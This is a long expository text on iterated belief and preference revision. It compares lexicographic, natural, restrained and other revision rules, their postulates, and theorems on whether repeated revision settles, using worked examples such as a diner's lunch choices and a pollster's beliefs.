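Under lexicographic revision, the top level doesn't depend on the order of the inputs as long as at least one item fits all of them. This is because the ranking of any two items is decided by the latest input that one fits and the other doesn't. If there is no such input, their original order stands.

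Let x be an item that fits every input and y an item that fails at least one. The last input that separates them is one that x fits, so x ends above y. No input separates the items that fit every input from one another, so they keep their original order. The top level therefore consists of the items that ranked highest originally among those that fit every input, whatever order the inputs arrived in.

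The proof needs one item that fits all the inputs, and it isn't enough for each pair of inputs to share an item. Suppose one input favours x and y, another favours y and z, and a third favours x and z. The winner is the item that fits the last two inputs, so it depends on the order in which the inputs arrive.

Under restrained revision, the order of two inputs can matter even when some item fits both. Booth and Meyer say that A and B counteract if the best items that fit A all fail B, and the best items that fit B all fail A. Sam's two preferences counteract because his best meat-free lunch is cold and his best hot lunch contains meat. Booth and Meyer prove that if two inputs counteract, revising by A and then B gives the same beliefs as revising by B alone. Otherwise, it gives the same beliefs as accepting both at once. The order therefore changes the top level exactly when the inputs counteract.

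Booth and Meyer give an example in which this turns out badly. A teacher believes that one of the boys won a mathematics competition. Each boy in turn says that the winner was either himself or one of the girls, and the teacher believes each of them. All the statements can be true only if a girl won, and lexicographic revision leads the teacher to that conclusion. Restrained revision leads the teacher to believe that the last boy to speak won.

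Other cases favour restrained revision. A tourist sees a red creature, hears from a local that anything red there is a bird, and then sees that the creature isn't a bird. Lexicographic revision makes the tourist give up the belief that the creature is red, while restrained revision preserves it. But if the creature only seemed red and the remark came from a bird expert, Booth and Meyer think it reasonable to give up that belief. The inputs have the same form in both versions, and only the reliability of the sources differs. Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent shouldn't use the same rule every time, but offer no general method for choosing.

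Preferences have no sources of this kind, though a person may hold some preferences more firmly than others. Sam cannot tell from the four-lunch ranking whether his liking for hot food should override his liking for meat-free food or be combined with it.

### The independence postulate

Darwiche and Pearl argued against natural revision, but their postulates allow it. In their example, someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, then sees clearly that it is red, and finally hears from an expert that it isn't a bird. The expert's report gives no reason to doubt the colour, but under natural revision the observer stops believing that the animal is red.

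This happens because natural revision raises only the best items that fit the input. At the start, red birds and other birds are tied at the top, and red non-birds and other non-birds are tied below. When the observer sees that the animal is red, red birds move to the top, while the two kinds of non-bird stay tied. When the observer then learns that the animal is not a bird, the non-birds move up together, so the observer no longer has a view about its colour. Jin and Thielscher describe this as an unintended dependence of the belief about colour on the belief that the animal is a bird. One contradiction can wipe out everything the agent has learned since forming the belief it contradicts.

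They add a postulate of independence to prevent this, and Booth and Meyer proposed the same one separately:

If Bel(S∗B) doesn't contain not-A, then Bel(S∗A∗B) contains A.

The matching condition on rankings is that if an item that fits A ranked at least as high as one that doesn't, it must rank strictly higher after the revision. This is stronger than C3 and C4 together. It rules out natural revision but allows lexicographic and restrained revision. In the example, red non-birds move above other non-birds when the observer sees the colour, so the observer still believes the animal is red after the expert says it isn't a bird.

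A choice of holiday illustrates the condition. Someone wants to go to the sea and doesn't mind whether she travels by train or plane. She comes to prefer the train, and later decides she would rather go to the mountains. Under natural revision, she is again indifferent between train and plane, while under independence she still prefers the train. Booth, Meyer and Wong, in *A Bad Day Surfing is Better than a Good Day Working*, compare the condition to a principle of fair voting. If the old ranking and the new input were two voters, an option that at least one ranks higher and neither ranks lower should win.

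Forgetting is sometimes right, however. Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, tells of Bruno, whose cat escapes at a railway station. He hears meowing under a parked truck, and then learns that his cat is safe inside the station. He should still believe that he heard meowing, but natural revision drops that belief. If he had only seen something move, and had taken it for a cat because his own was loose, he should stop believing it was a cat once he knows where his own is, as natural revision has him do. Liberatore concludes that natural revision accepts an input only under current conditions. Likewise, natural revision describes Sam well if he wants a meat-free lunch only because today's salad looks good, but not if he has become a vegetarian.

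Independence doesn't help the lentil soup either, because it only requires changes between items that were tied or already in the right order. Jin and Thielscher's own rule, reinforcement revision, does better by recording how far apart the items are. Each item has a number, with 0 for the best. To accept an input of strength m, the agent finds the lowest number among the items that fit, subtracts it from each of their numbers, and adds m to the number of every item that doesn't fit.

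Let Sam's lunches start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with strength 1 for both inputs. After A, the salad has 0, the ham sandwich 1, the lentil soup 2 and the chicken soup 3. B then gives the lentil soup 0, the salad and chicken soup 1, and the ham sandwich 2. Applying B before A gives the same final numbers. But if the lentil soup starts at 6, the chicken soup comes first when B is the last input, and the salad comes first when A is. So this rule ranks the compromise, lentil soup, first when it doesn't start too far down the ranking, and otherwise the outcome depends on the order of the inputs.

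Researchers now often add a fifth postulate, Independence, to these four. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) generalises all five to agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs.

### The conflict with relevance

The logician Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999 that if an agent's beliefs divide into unrelated subjects, news about one subject should leave beliefs about the others unchanged. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that no revision rule that satisfies the modified AGM postulates can satisfy this axiom together with Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates, although it seems as harmless as they do.

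Relevance conflicts with C2 in a simple case. Someone believes that a shop is open and that a train is on time. She learns, as a single input, that the shop is closed and the train is on time, and then learns that the train is late. By relevance, news about the train shouldn't affect what she believes about the shop, so she should still believe that it is closed. But the second input contradicts the first, so by C2 she should end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had never received the first. Without the first input, relevance would have preserved her original belief that the shop is open, so she should now believe that it is open.

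Aravanis and colleagues show that whenever an agent's beliefs divide into separate subjects, relevance conflicts with each of the four postulates for some ranking and some input. For C2, there is such an input for every ranking that could lie behind those beliefs. The independence postulate also conflicts with relevance, because it implies C3 and C4.

For options, relevance keeps a change in one criterion from affecting the others. Suppose someone's ideal evening is curry and jazz. She comes to prefer pizza with jazz, and later comes to prefer evenings with rock music. By relevance, she should now want pizza and rock. By C2, she should want curry and rock, since the new preference rules out the pizza-and-jazz evening. Relevance is the better principle if she changed her mind about food and the jazz was incidental. C2 is more plausible if she wanted that particular combination. Chandler and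 Booth distinguish these cases by letting an agent accept a set of inputs at once without joining them into one claim. An agent who cares about several things separately has a reason to resist C2 that an agent with a single goal doesn't have.

The conflict also rules out some natural measures of small change. Dalal's rule, which ranks situations by how many basic facts they change, satisfies relevance, so it can't satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The film user in the last section, who counts reversed pairs, has a similar problem. Starting from arthouse film, biopic, comedy, the user accepts "comedy over arthouse" and breaks the tie by putting the comedy first, which gives comedy, arthouse, biopic. If the user then accepts "comedy over arthouse and biopic over arthouse" as a single second input, the closest ranking is comedy, biopic, arthouse. The second input implies the first, so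 by C1 the user should end with the ranking that the second input alone would have produced, which is biopic, comedy, arthouse. The user fails C1 because each step measures distance from the latest ranking and keeps no record of the one before.

### Making the result unique

The postulates allow several outcomes even when an agent's ranking is known, and Booth and Chandler argue that this is sometimes correct. Two people may both believe that neither of two friends will go to a remote party, and may rank all the possibilities identically. One of them thinks the friends dislike each other, and the other thinks they have never met. Both then hear that the first friend is going, and later that the second is. The person who thinks the friends dislike each other may conclude that the first has dropped out, while the other person expects to see both.

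The same can happen with tastes. Two diners both rank having neither wine nor beer with dinner first, having either one alone second, and having both last. Each then comes to want wine and, later, beer. The diner who sees the drinks as alternatives now wants only beer, and the one who sees no connection between them wants both.

Aravanis and colleagues prove a similar result. Under some policies that satisfy all four postulates, an agent returns to exactly the same ranking it had before but then responds differently to the same input. No rule that depends only on the ranking can reproduce these policies.

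Storing more information can settle the outcome. Booth and colleagues give every option a good-day and a bad-day version and rank all of these together, so someone might prefer a bad day of surfing to a good day at work. A new input gives a good day to the options that fit it and a bad day to the rest, which completely determines the new ranking of options. If Sam ranks every good day above every bad day, this is lexicographic revision. But the input doesn't determine a new ranking of the good and bad days, so the same problem arises for that larger ranking. Booth and Meyer had expected the problem to recur each time more information is added to the state, but they conjectured that at some level every revision would have a unique result.

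Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, instead add postulates, for a total of six, and prove that exactly one result meets them all. A belief algebra compares sets of items rather than single items. For options, such a comparison can be read to mean that the best of one set beats everything in another. A belief algebra can therefore represent preference gaps, as when someone prefers choosing from a, b and c to getting d but can't name which of the three beats d. Both the old state and the input are belief algebras. The new state must contain everything in the input, come only from the old state and the input, and keep as much of the old state as the other postulates permit.

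When the old ranking and the input are both complete rankings, the input decides every comparison it doesn't leave tied, and the old ranking breaks the ties. If the input only divides the options into two groups, this is lexicographic revision. Uniqueness removes one source of path dependence, the arbitrary choice between equally good results, but the order of inputs still matters because the latest input always takes priority. Sam's two preferences still give w4 w3 w2 w1 in one order and w4 w2 w3 w1 in the other. If each input is a full ranking without ties, the last one replaces everything before it.

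Meng and colleagues motivate their proposal with agents that manage city traffic together, start with the same beliefs, and must stay in agreement as reports come in. Their theorem guarantees agreement when every agent receives the same reports in the same order. If one agent hears about a road closure and then a crash, and another hears about them in the opposite order, they can still end up with different rankings.

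## Theorems on whether repeated revision settles

An agent can obey every postulate in the last section and still never stop changing its mind. Smets's *Learning by Questions and Answers* gives the plainest case, in which an agent hears p, then not-p, then p again, without end, and keeps reversing its ranking because it accepts each input as it comes. More surprisingly, an agent can fail to settle even when everything it hears is true.

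Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, study an agent who considers finitely many situations, one of them the actual one, and ranks them by plausibility. Every input is true when it arrives, but it may concern the agent's own beliefs as well as the world. They show that learning need not come to an end, though they remark that with finitely many situations and only true information it seems almost obvious that it must.

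### A true sentence that flips a belief for ever

In their example, Charles, a pollster, thinks Mary is most likely to vote Democrat, less likely to stay at home, and least likely to vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. If Charles hears that she won't vote Democrat, his response depends on how much he trusts the source.

- If he thinks the source infallible, he deletes the situation in which she votes Democrat. This rule is called conditioning.
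- If he trusts the source strongly but not completely, he uses lexicographic revision, which gives the ranking home, Republican, Democrat.
- If he has only heard a rumour, he uses natural revision, which gives home, Democrat, Republican.

Under all three rules he now believes that Mary will stay at home. If he then learns that she will vote after all, the first two rules lead him to "Republican", which is the right conclusion, while natural revision takes him back to "Democrat".

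Now suppose someone tells Charles that either Mary will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. This is true however often he hears it, because she will vote Republican. But the other situations that fit the sentence depend on what Charles believes at the time. While he expects her to vote Democrat, he would be wrong if she stayed at home, so staying at home fits the sentence and voting Democrat doesn't. Once he expects her not to vote Democrat, the reverse holds, because he would be wrong only if she did.

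| Times he has heard the sentence | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Democrat, home, Republican | Democrat, home, Republican |
| 1 | home, Democrat, Republican | home, Republican, Democrat |
| 2 | Democrat, home, Republican | Republican, Democrat, home |
| 3 | home, Democrat, Republican | Republican, Democrat, home |

Under natural revision, Charles alternates forever between two opposite beliefs. The actual situation stays last in his ranking because each announcement also fits a situation ranked above it. He could work out the truth from any two consecutive announcements if he kept both, since one rules out "Democrat" and the other rules out "home". Under lexicographic revision he keeps both, so he believes the truth after the second announcement.

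Smets points out that a sentence about someone's beliefs can tell her something new about the world, even though she already knows what she believes. Someone who hears "you are wrong about p" can check what she believes about p and conclude the opposite. The sentence is then no longer true, so she can't learn it a second time. AGM requires the agent to believe each new input. For this reason, van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, call this requirement the most controversial AGM postulate when inputs can be about beliefs. Baltag and Smets require only that the agent believe the input was true when it arrived.

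When a sentence states a plain fact about the world, repeating the revision changes nothing. After the first time, natural revision has already put the best situations that fit the sentence on top, and lexicographic revision has already put all the situations that fit it above the rest. But alternating between two plain facts can keep natural revision from settling. This happened in the last section with Sam's preferences for meat-free and for hot lunches, and the lentil soup, which fits both, never moved up.

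### Why lexicographic revision settles

Baltag and Smets's main theorem is that when an agent uses lexicographic revision and every input is true, its beliefs stop changing after finitely many steps.

The situations that rank at least as high as the actual one form a group that can only shrink. A situation from outside could join only by fitting an input that the actual situation fails, but the actual situation fits every input. A member that fails an input drops below the actual situation and leaves the group. Since the group is finite, it shrinks only finitely often. Whenever it doesn't shrink, all its members fit the input and keep their order. The agent's beliefs depend on the top level, which always lies inside the group, so they can change only when the group loses a member. With n situations, this happens at most n − 1 times.

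The size of this group can only fall, like the number of unlocked pairs in the agent who locked its judgments. Under natural revision the group never grows either, but it is not guaranteed to shrink. A member can fail an input and stay in, because only the best fitting situations move. Charles's group, for example, keeps all three members forever.

The theorem covers only what the agent believes now, not what it would believe if it learned something further, which depends on the lower levels of the ranking. Suppose Charles's informant says instead, "If you learned for certain that Mary won't vote Republican, you would then be wrong about whether she votes Democrat." Under lexicographic revision, Charles again puts "Republican" first after two announcements and keeps it there, but from then on "Democrat" and "home" swap places each time he hears the sentence. The same thing can happen without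 any sentence about beliefs. If Sam's two lunch preferences alternate, the salad and the chicken soup keep swapping second place.

Baltag and Smets prove that the whole ranking does settle when the agent keeps hearing the same true sentence, provided the sentence mentions only what the agent currently believes or knows, and not what it would believe on learning more. They show that after finitely many true answers, an agent who uses conditioning or lexicographic revision will predict every later answer in the sequence correctly. If the answers together single out the actual situation, the agent ends up believing the whole truth. Under conditioning it also knows the whole truth, because it has deleted every other possibility. Under lexicographic revision it never finds out that it has reached the whole truth, since for all it knows the next input could change its mind.

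### What each rule can learn

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, ask which rules find the truth when there may be infinitely many situations. The inputs are plain observations, all of them true, and every true observation eventually arrives. The agent learns the actual situation if, from some point on, its top level contains only that situation. A problem is learnable if some method of any kind would succeed whichever situation were actual.

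Suppose someone wants to know whether only robins, only wrens, or both visit her garden. She can see a robin or a wren, but no observation tells her that wrens never come. Conditioning solves the problem if she starts by ranking "both" last. If both birds come, she eventually sees one of each and deletes the other two situations. If only robins come, she never deletes "both", but "only robins" stays above it. If she had ranked "both" first, she would have kept believing it however many robins she saw.

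Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision can each solve every learnable problem, provided the agent starts with a suitable ranking. They construct the ranking using a result from learning theory, that a problem is learnable exactly when each situation has a tell-tale, a finite set of observations that all hold in it but don't all hold in any narrower situation. One situation is narrower than another if everything observable in the first is also observable in the second, but not the other way round. The tell-tale for "both" is a robin and a wren, and the tell-tale for "only robins" is a robin.

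The starting ranking then puts each situation above all the others that fit its tell-tale. This could produce a cycle, so Baltag and colleagues first enlarge some tell-tales to prevent cycles. Once the agent has observed the whole tell-tale of the actual situation, every other situation it hasn't deleted also fits that tell-tale, and so ranks below the actual one.

Natural revision cannot solve the garden problem from any starting ranking. If "both" ranks above "only robins" or level with it, seeing robins will never put "only robins" alone on top, and the same goes for wrens. If "both" ranks below the other two and both birds come, each sighting of a robin puts "only robins" on top and each sighting of a wren puts "only wrens" there. Sam's canteen has the same structure, with the lentil soup in the place of "both".

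When there are infinitely many situations, even conditioning can need a strange starting ranking. Suppose an agent has to find a whole number and hears only upper bounds, such as "at most 8" or "at most 9". It should believe the number is the lowest bound it has heard. But if it starts with a favourite, say 5, and the number is 8, everything it hears is also true of 5, so it never has a reason to change its mind. To succeed, it must rank every number as less plausible than the next one up, so that no number comes first. Baltag and colleagues prove more generally that no rule that leaves beliefs alone when an input agrees with them can solve every learnable problem if it starts from a ranking in which every group of situations has a best member.

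Natural revision does better if the agent can observe what is false as well as what is true. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) proves that natural revision then solves every problem with finitely many situations, as long as the agent starts with all of them tied. Each observation removes from the top level the situations that don't fit it, but the actual situation always stays. Baltag and colleagues give a finite counterexample to natural revision in this setting, but it omits the negative observations, so it doesn't conflict with the later theorem.

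### Memory and errors

The philosopher Kevin Kelly writes on his web page that he is astonished nobody had asked whether the rules proposed for rational belief revision are good at finding true beliefs. His 1998 work on the question found that a learner using rules with a strict standard of minimal change can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past, a weakness he called inductive amnesia.

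A lamp that lights up once a day shows what this kind of forgetting looks like under natural revision. The observer thinks it most likely that the lamp is always green, next that it is always red, and last that it is green on the first day and red from then on, which is the truth. On day one the lamp is green, as expected. On day two it is red, so "always red", the highest-ranked theory that fits, moves to the top. The observer now correctly predicts red for every later day, but believes that the lamp was red on day one too. If someone reminds her that it was green, "always green" returns to the top, and she is right about day one but wrongly predicts green for later days. In a case this small she could avoid the problem by ranking the true theory second. Kelly proposed that revision rules in general should be required to avoid inductive amnesia.

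The theorems so far assume that every observation is true. Van Benthem and Smets point out that AGM gives great weight to the latest input, which can override long contrary experience, so a single false report may do a lot of damage. Baltag and colleagues therefore also consider an agent who receives finitely many false observations, each of which a later observation corrects. Conditioning fails because the first false report deletes the actual situation, and no later observation can restore it. Lexicographic revision can still learn everything learnable, provided the agent can observe negations.

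Lexicographic revision succeeds because a correction completely cancels the error. After hearing "not-p", the agent ranks all situations without p above all situations with p. Situations within each group are alike with respect to p, so the earlier, mistaken "p" can't have affected their order. The ranking is exactly what it would have been if the agent had never heard "p". Likewise, if Sam comes to prefer hot lunches and later comes to prefer cold ones, the earlier preference has no effect on the final ranking.

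Natural revision can fail after errors even when the agent starts by ranking every possibility equally. In a retelling of a two-fact case from Baccini and colleagues, a café is open and it isn't raining. Someone with no opinion on either hears two false reports, first that it is raining and next that the café is closed. They then hear a correction, that the café is open, and from then on they hear only that it isn't raining.

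1. "Raining" puts the two rainy situations on top, still tied.
2. "Closed" puts "raining and closed" first, with "raining and open" second.
3. "Open" puts "raining and open" first. The two dry situations are still tied at the bottom.
4. "Not raining" moves both dry situations to the top together.

Although someone corrected that error, she now has no view about whether the café is open, and hearing more about the weather will never give her one. Baccini and colleagues show that no other starting ranking works for these four situations either, even without errors.

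### What could take the place of truth

In these theorems, the actual situation matters only because it fits every input. For preferences, an option that fits every new preference can play the same role, whether or not it is correct in any further sense. The argument for lexicographic revision still holds, because each revision can only remove options from those ranked at least as high as that option. The agent's favourite therefore changes at most n − 1 times among n options.

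If at least one option satisfies every input, the favourite settles and, as the last section showed, doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. So if a flat-hunter keeps adding requirements and at least one flat meets them all, her favourite eventually stops changing, and she would have ended up with the same one had she thought of the requirements in a different order.

If no flat meets all her criteria, lexicographic revision can cycle forever. Suppose x is cheap and central, y is central and quiet, and z is quiet and cheap, and she starts with the ranking x, y, z. If her attention keeps cycling from centrality to quiet to price, her ranking never settles.

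1. "Central is better" leaves x, y, z.
2. "Quiet is better" gives y, z, x.
3. "Cheap is better" gives z, x, y.
4. "Central is better" gives x, y, z again.

Any two of her requirements can be met together, and each flat becomes the favourite in turn. The theorem about true inputs excludes this case by assumption, because the actual situation satisfies every true input. The case can still arise for someone who wants several things that no single option provides.

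An agent's new preferences can also depend on its current ones, as Charles's sentence did. Suppose a diner decides that anything would be better than his usual choice. No dish can satisfy this preference for long, because each new favorite becomes the usual choice. Lexicographic revision then cycles him through the whole menu, while natural revision only swaps his top two dishes back and forth.

New preferences that compare two particular options need separate treatment. For these, the counterpart of the actual situation is a ranking that satisfies every new preference. Suppose the film user ranks biopic over arthouse film over comedy (bac), and the preferences "c over b" and "b over a" arrive alternately. The ranking cba satisfies both, but repairs that reverse as few pairs as possible can still fail to reach it.

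- From bac, the smallest repairs for "c over b" are cba and acb. The user picks acb, which keeps "a over c".
- From acb, the smallest repairs for "b over a" are cba and bac. The user picks bac, which again keeps "a over c".

The user alternates forever between bac and acb, each of which reverses two pairs of cba. If the user had broken the tie the other way even once, the repairs would have stopped at cba. The loop occurs because the user protects "a over c", which neither new judgment contradicts alone but the two together rule out.

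### Changes that all favour one ranking

Ertemel's model of directional revision, which appeared among the small cases, guarantees that the agent never goes back, even though the model has no notion of truth. It uses two fixed rankings of the options, one by their consequences now and one by their consequences later. In Ertemel's example, a household with a little money to spare can replace a car that still works, or keep the car and give more to charity. Replacing the car ranks higher on consequences now, while keeping it and giving more ranks higher on consequences later.

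The household's overall preference is a ranking separate from its present and later ones, and it can change as the household deliberates. Reversals may only favour the option that is better later, and the household never starts out preferring an option that is worse both now and later. So every switch from a given menu moves up the later ranking and down the present one. The household can't return to an abandoned choice, because that would mean moving down the later ranking.

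This also limits the number of switches more tightly than the size of the menu does. Suppose the household can buy a new car and give little, buy a used car and give more, or keep its old car and give most. It can switch at most twice. A fourth option that is worse than the first on both counts, such as buying the new car on expensive credit and giving nothing, doesn't raise the limit, because the household can't switch between those two options.

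Ertemel insists that the later ranking is not a target for the household's overall preference, since the household may stop anywhere along the way. This is true of where the household ends up, but the proof needs a fixed ranking that every change respects, and the later ranking serves that purpose, as the actual situation does for Charles. If the later ranking has no ties, it is also the only overall ranking that no further permitted change could alter, because any other ranking still has a pair of neighbours that disagrees with the later ranking and could be reversed.

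Without that fixed standard, repeated revision isn't guaranteed to settle. A household that gives more weight to the future in January, more to present comfort in February, and keeps alternating can buy and regret the same car indefinitely, even though each change moves toward a sensible consideration. Ertemel's theorem therefore applies to an agent whose changes already share a direction. Small repairs don't ensure this, because an agent who fixes a preference cycle by reversing whichever comparison it holds least firmly has no reason to favour the same criterion each time.

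The assumption can at least be tested. If someone choosing repeatedly from the same menu switches from one option to another and back while the emphasis on later consequences only increases, then at least one of Ertemel's assumptions is false for that person.

### Is the most conservative repair the worst?

Baltag and Smets conclude from their results that the more conservative the revision rule, the harder it is to get closer to the truth, even when all the information is true and new. Natural revision, the most conservative of their three rules, is the one that loops.

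The gap also appears outside specially constructed cases. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) tested the three rules on series of 200 random problems, where each problem had about five situations and twelve possible observations. The starting rankings were random and the observations were all true. Lexicographic revision found the actual situation in 97 to 99 per cent of the tests, conditioning in 94 to 98 per cent, and natural revision in 77 to 82 per cent. Even the stronger rules sometimes failed because some of the problems were not learnable.

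The conclusion is less secure as a general claim about a scale from conservative to radical rules, because it rests on three rules whose ranking depends on the conditions. When errors can occur, conditioning, the most radical of the three, fails just as natural revision does, while lexicographic revision, which lies between them, still succeeds. The results of Baccini and colleagues also suggest that natural revision fails mainly because of the earlier opinions it preserves. If Sam had started with no preference among the four lunches, natural revision would have taken him to the lentil soup in two steps and left him there. This doesn't help much with preference repair, since an agent with no earlier preferences has nothing to repair.

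"Conservative" can also mean reluctant to accept an input at all, which affects settling differently. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model stubborn agents, who act on a report only after hearing it a certain number of times. They prove that stubbornness makes each of the three rules strictly worse at learning, because an agent may never take in a fact it hears only once. But stubborn agents change their minds less often, and one that ignored every input would settle immediately. The agent who locks its judgments stops for the same reason. Natural revision accepts every input and then changes as little as it can, so it lacks the stability that comes from refusing inputs and doesn't keep enough of what it has accepted.

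Natural revision settles better than lexicographic revision in one respect. If an input already holds throughout the top level, natural revision changes nothing, as Baltag and colleagues note, while lexicographic revision may still reorder the levels below. So once an agent's favourites stop changing under natural revision, the entire ranking stops changing too. Under lexicographic revision, the lower levels can keep changing after the favourites settle, so when the lentil soup has sold out, what Sam eats still depends on which preference came last.

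## What repeated revision does to ties, levels and variety

An agent's favourites can settle while the rest of its ranking loses its original variety. The variety that can survive depends partly on which rankings the revision rule can still produce after many steps, whether variety is measured by gaps and ties, by levels or by criteria.

### Which rankings a rule can reach

Postulates constrain a single revision. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, instead asks which other rankings a rule can reach from a given ranking through some sequence of inputs. Five of the abilities that Liberatore defines matter for variety.

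- A learnable rule can turn a complete tie, with every item on one level, into any ranking.
- An equating rule can make any two items tied, whatever their order was before.
- A dogmatic rule can produce any ranking with two levels, with a chosen group on top and everything else tied below.
- A plastic rule can turn any ranking into any other except the complete tie.
- An amnesic rule can return from any ranking to the complete tie. (The rule called amnesic revision in an earlier section is something else, since it keeps the new input.)

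Liberatore doesn't present these abilities as requirements. Someone who knows nothing about a Greek island needs a learnable rule to find out about its beaches, but losing every opinion may be harmful. The ten rules in the comparison fall into three families, and rules within the third family differ on the last ability.

| Rules | Learnable | Equating | Dogmatic | Plastic | Amnesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
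| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full meet, plain severe | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Radical | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The rules outside the first row discard some old distinctions. Very radical revision, for example, keeps the old order among the items that fit the input and places all the others in a single tie below them. Severe revision puts the best fitting items first and merges the levels they have overtaken. Radical revision treats the items on the lowest level as impossible. It is different from the "radical upgrade" that some authors equate with lexicographic revision.

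Liberatore writes about beliefs, but the proofs use only the ranking and the way an input divides it, so they also apply to a person who adopts general preferences, such as "hot lunches are better".

### Rules that only split levels

The first row of the table follows from this theorem. If a rule always puts each level of the new ranking inside a single level of the old one, it can never tie two items that it has separated.

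No sequence of revisions can tie x and y once they are on different levels. Each new level lies inside a single old level, so if x and y share a level after a revision, they already shared one before it.

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all meet the condition. Lexicographic and restrained revision split each level into the items that fit the input and the items that don't. Natural revision splits only the level containing the best items that fit the input. None of them merges items from different levels.

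The number of levels therefore never falls, because each old level contains at least one new one. It also can't rise forever, because n options fill at most n levels, so someone who starts with all n options tied can split levels at most n − 1 times. After the last split, the same options stay grouped together, although the order of the groups may keep changing.

For example, a user starts with no preference among an arthouse film (a), a biopic (b) and a comedy (c), and then comes to like one film after another. The table holds for all three rules, because Liberatore proves that they agree whenever all the items that fit the input share a level.

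| New favourite | Ranking | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | a = b = c | 1 |
| a | a > b = c | 2 |
| b | b > a > c | 3 |
| c | c > b > a | 3 |
| a | a > c > b | 3 |
| b | b > a > c | 3 |

The ties are gone after two inputs, but the order keeps rotating as long as the favourites do. The first three inputs also show why these rules are learnable. The user can build any target ranking by favouring its films one at a time, from lowest to highest. To build c > b > a, for example, the user favours a, then b, then c.

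Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties. A user who starts with all three tied can reach all 13. After the first input, the user can reach only 8, and after the second, only the 6 without ties. Sam, who ranks four lunches without ties, can reach the 24 rankings that have no ties but not the 51 that do.

The number of levels can stay the same even when the original preferences are lost. Liking a and then b leaves the film user with three levels, b > a > c, whatever ranking they started from. Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, studies when an early input stops mattering under lexicographic revision. An earlier input affects only the pairs that later inputs leave tied, so it has no influence once the later inputs distinguish every pair of options.

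### Which ties survive

Under lexicographic revision from a complete tie, two options stay tied exactly when, for every input, both fit it or neither does. The order of the inputs affects the order of the levels but not which options stay tied. The same holds for restrained revision, because it splits every level in the same way.

Natural revision splits less, so the order of inputs can decide which tie survives. Suppose Sam starts with his four lunches tied, and comes to prefer meat-free lunches and then hot ones. The salad and the lentil soup move up first. The lentil soup then goes to the top alone, which leaves

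lentil soup > salad > ham sandwich = chicken soup.

With the two preferences in the other order, he ends with

lentil soup > chicken soup > ham sandwich = salad.

As the last section noted, he then stays with the lentil soup. Each order therefore preserves a different tie, as long as no other preferences arrive. Lexicographic and restrained revision would have left no ties in either order.

### Rules that merge levels

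Full meet revision puts the best items that fit the input on top and ties everything else. The result has exactly two levels, unless the ranking was a complete tie and the input fits every option. If the film user's likes arrive in the same order as before, full meet gives a > b = c, then b > a = c, then c > a = b, and so on. Under the splitting rules, the first two steps produced three levels, but here the second step restores the tie between a and c that the first had broken.

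Sam's strict ranking shows more of the difference. He alternates between preferring meat-free and hot lunches, as in the section on postulates.

| New preference | Natural | Severe | Full meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | ham > salad > chicken > lentil | ham > salad > chicken > lentil | ham > salad > chicken > lentil |
| meat-free | salad > ham > chicken > lentil | salad > ham > chicken > lentil | salad > ham = chicken = lentil |
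| hot | chicken > salad > ham > lentil | chicken > ham = salad > lentil | chicken = lentil > ham = salad |
| meat-free | salad > chicken > ham > lentil | salad > ham = chicken > lentil | lentil > ham = salad = chicken |
| hot | chicken > salad > ham > lentil | chicken > ham = salad > lentil | lentil > ham = salad = chicken |

Natural revision keeps all four levels but, as before, never leads Sam to the lentil soup. Full meet leads him to it at the third step and keeps him there, because the first step erased the fact that he had ranked it last. Forgetting helps him here, but if he fancies a ham sandwich the next day, he is left with ham first and the other three tied, and his liking for hot or meat-free food is lost.

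Severe revision lies between the two. It merges some levels, so ties appear and disappear, but it leaves the lentil soup at the bottom because it doesn't change the levels below the best-fitting item.

Merging can also restore a particular tie. Suppose Sam wants to change his original ranking to one with the ham sandwich first, the salad and chicken soup tied, and the lentil soup last. Under severe revision, he can favour the salad, then the chicken soup, then the ham sandwich. The second step ties the salad with the ham sandwich, and the third ties the salad with the chicken soup instead. No series of inputs could produce this ranking from his original one under natural revision.

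Liberatore's general proof that severe revision is plastic first flattens almost the whole ranking and then rebuilds the target level by level. The number of revisions therefore grows with the size of the target, even if the target hardly differs from the starting point. Liberatore doubts that this is a natural way to make a small alteration. The proof shows that a lost tie can be recovered, but it doesn't show that a person making small repairs would recover it.

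Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, similarly claim that, on a finite set of situations, every rule then in use ends in one of two limits. Either one situation stands alone at the top, so that the agent has a definite opinion on every question, or the agent drops all its old beliefs whenever an input contradicts them. They place most of the rules that follow Darwiche and Pearl in the first group. The claim holds when the inputs are varied enough to separate all the situations, but not for every sequence. Sam's tied lunches, for example, stay tied forever if no input tells them apart.

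### Why complete indifference doesn't come back

The last column of the table has only one "yes", and a second theorem explains why. No rule is amnesic if it has these two properties:

- every item on the new top level fits the input;
- an input that fits every item changes nothing.

Suppose a revision rule puts only items that fit the input on the top level, and changes nothing when every item fits the input. If the rule produces a complete tie, all the items are on the top level, so they all fit the input. The input therefore changed nothing, and the ranking was already a complete tie. Someone who accepts each new preference and ignores empty ones can start out indifferent to everything, but can't become so later.

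The theorem doesn't cover full meet revision, which breaks the second property because, with three or more levels, an input that fits every item still ties all the items below the top. But full meet revision can't reach a complete tie either, because its top level holds every item only if they were all tied before. Radical revision breaks the first property. It treats items in the lowest level as impossible, so if the input is one of them, no item can go on top and the result is a complete tie.

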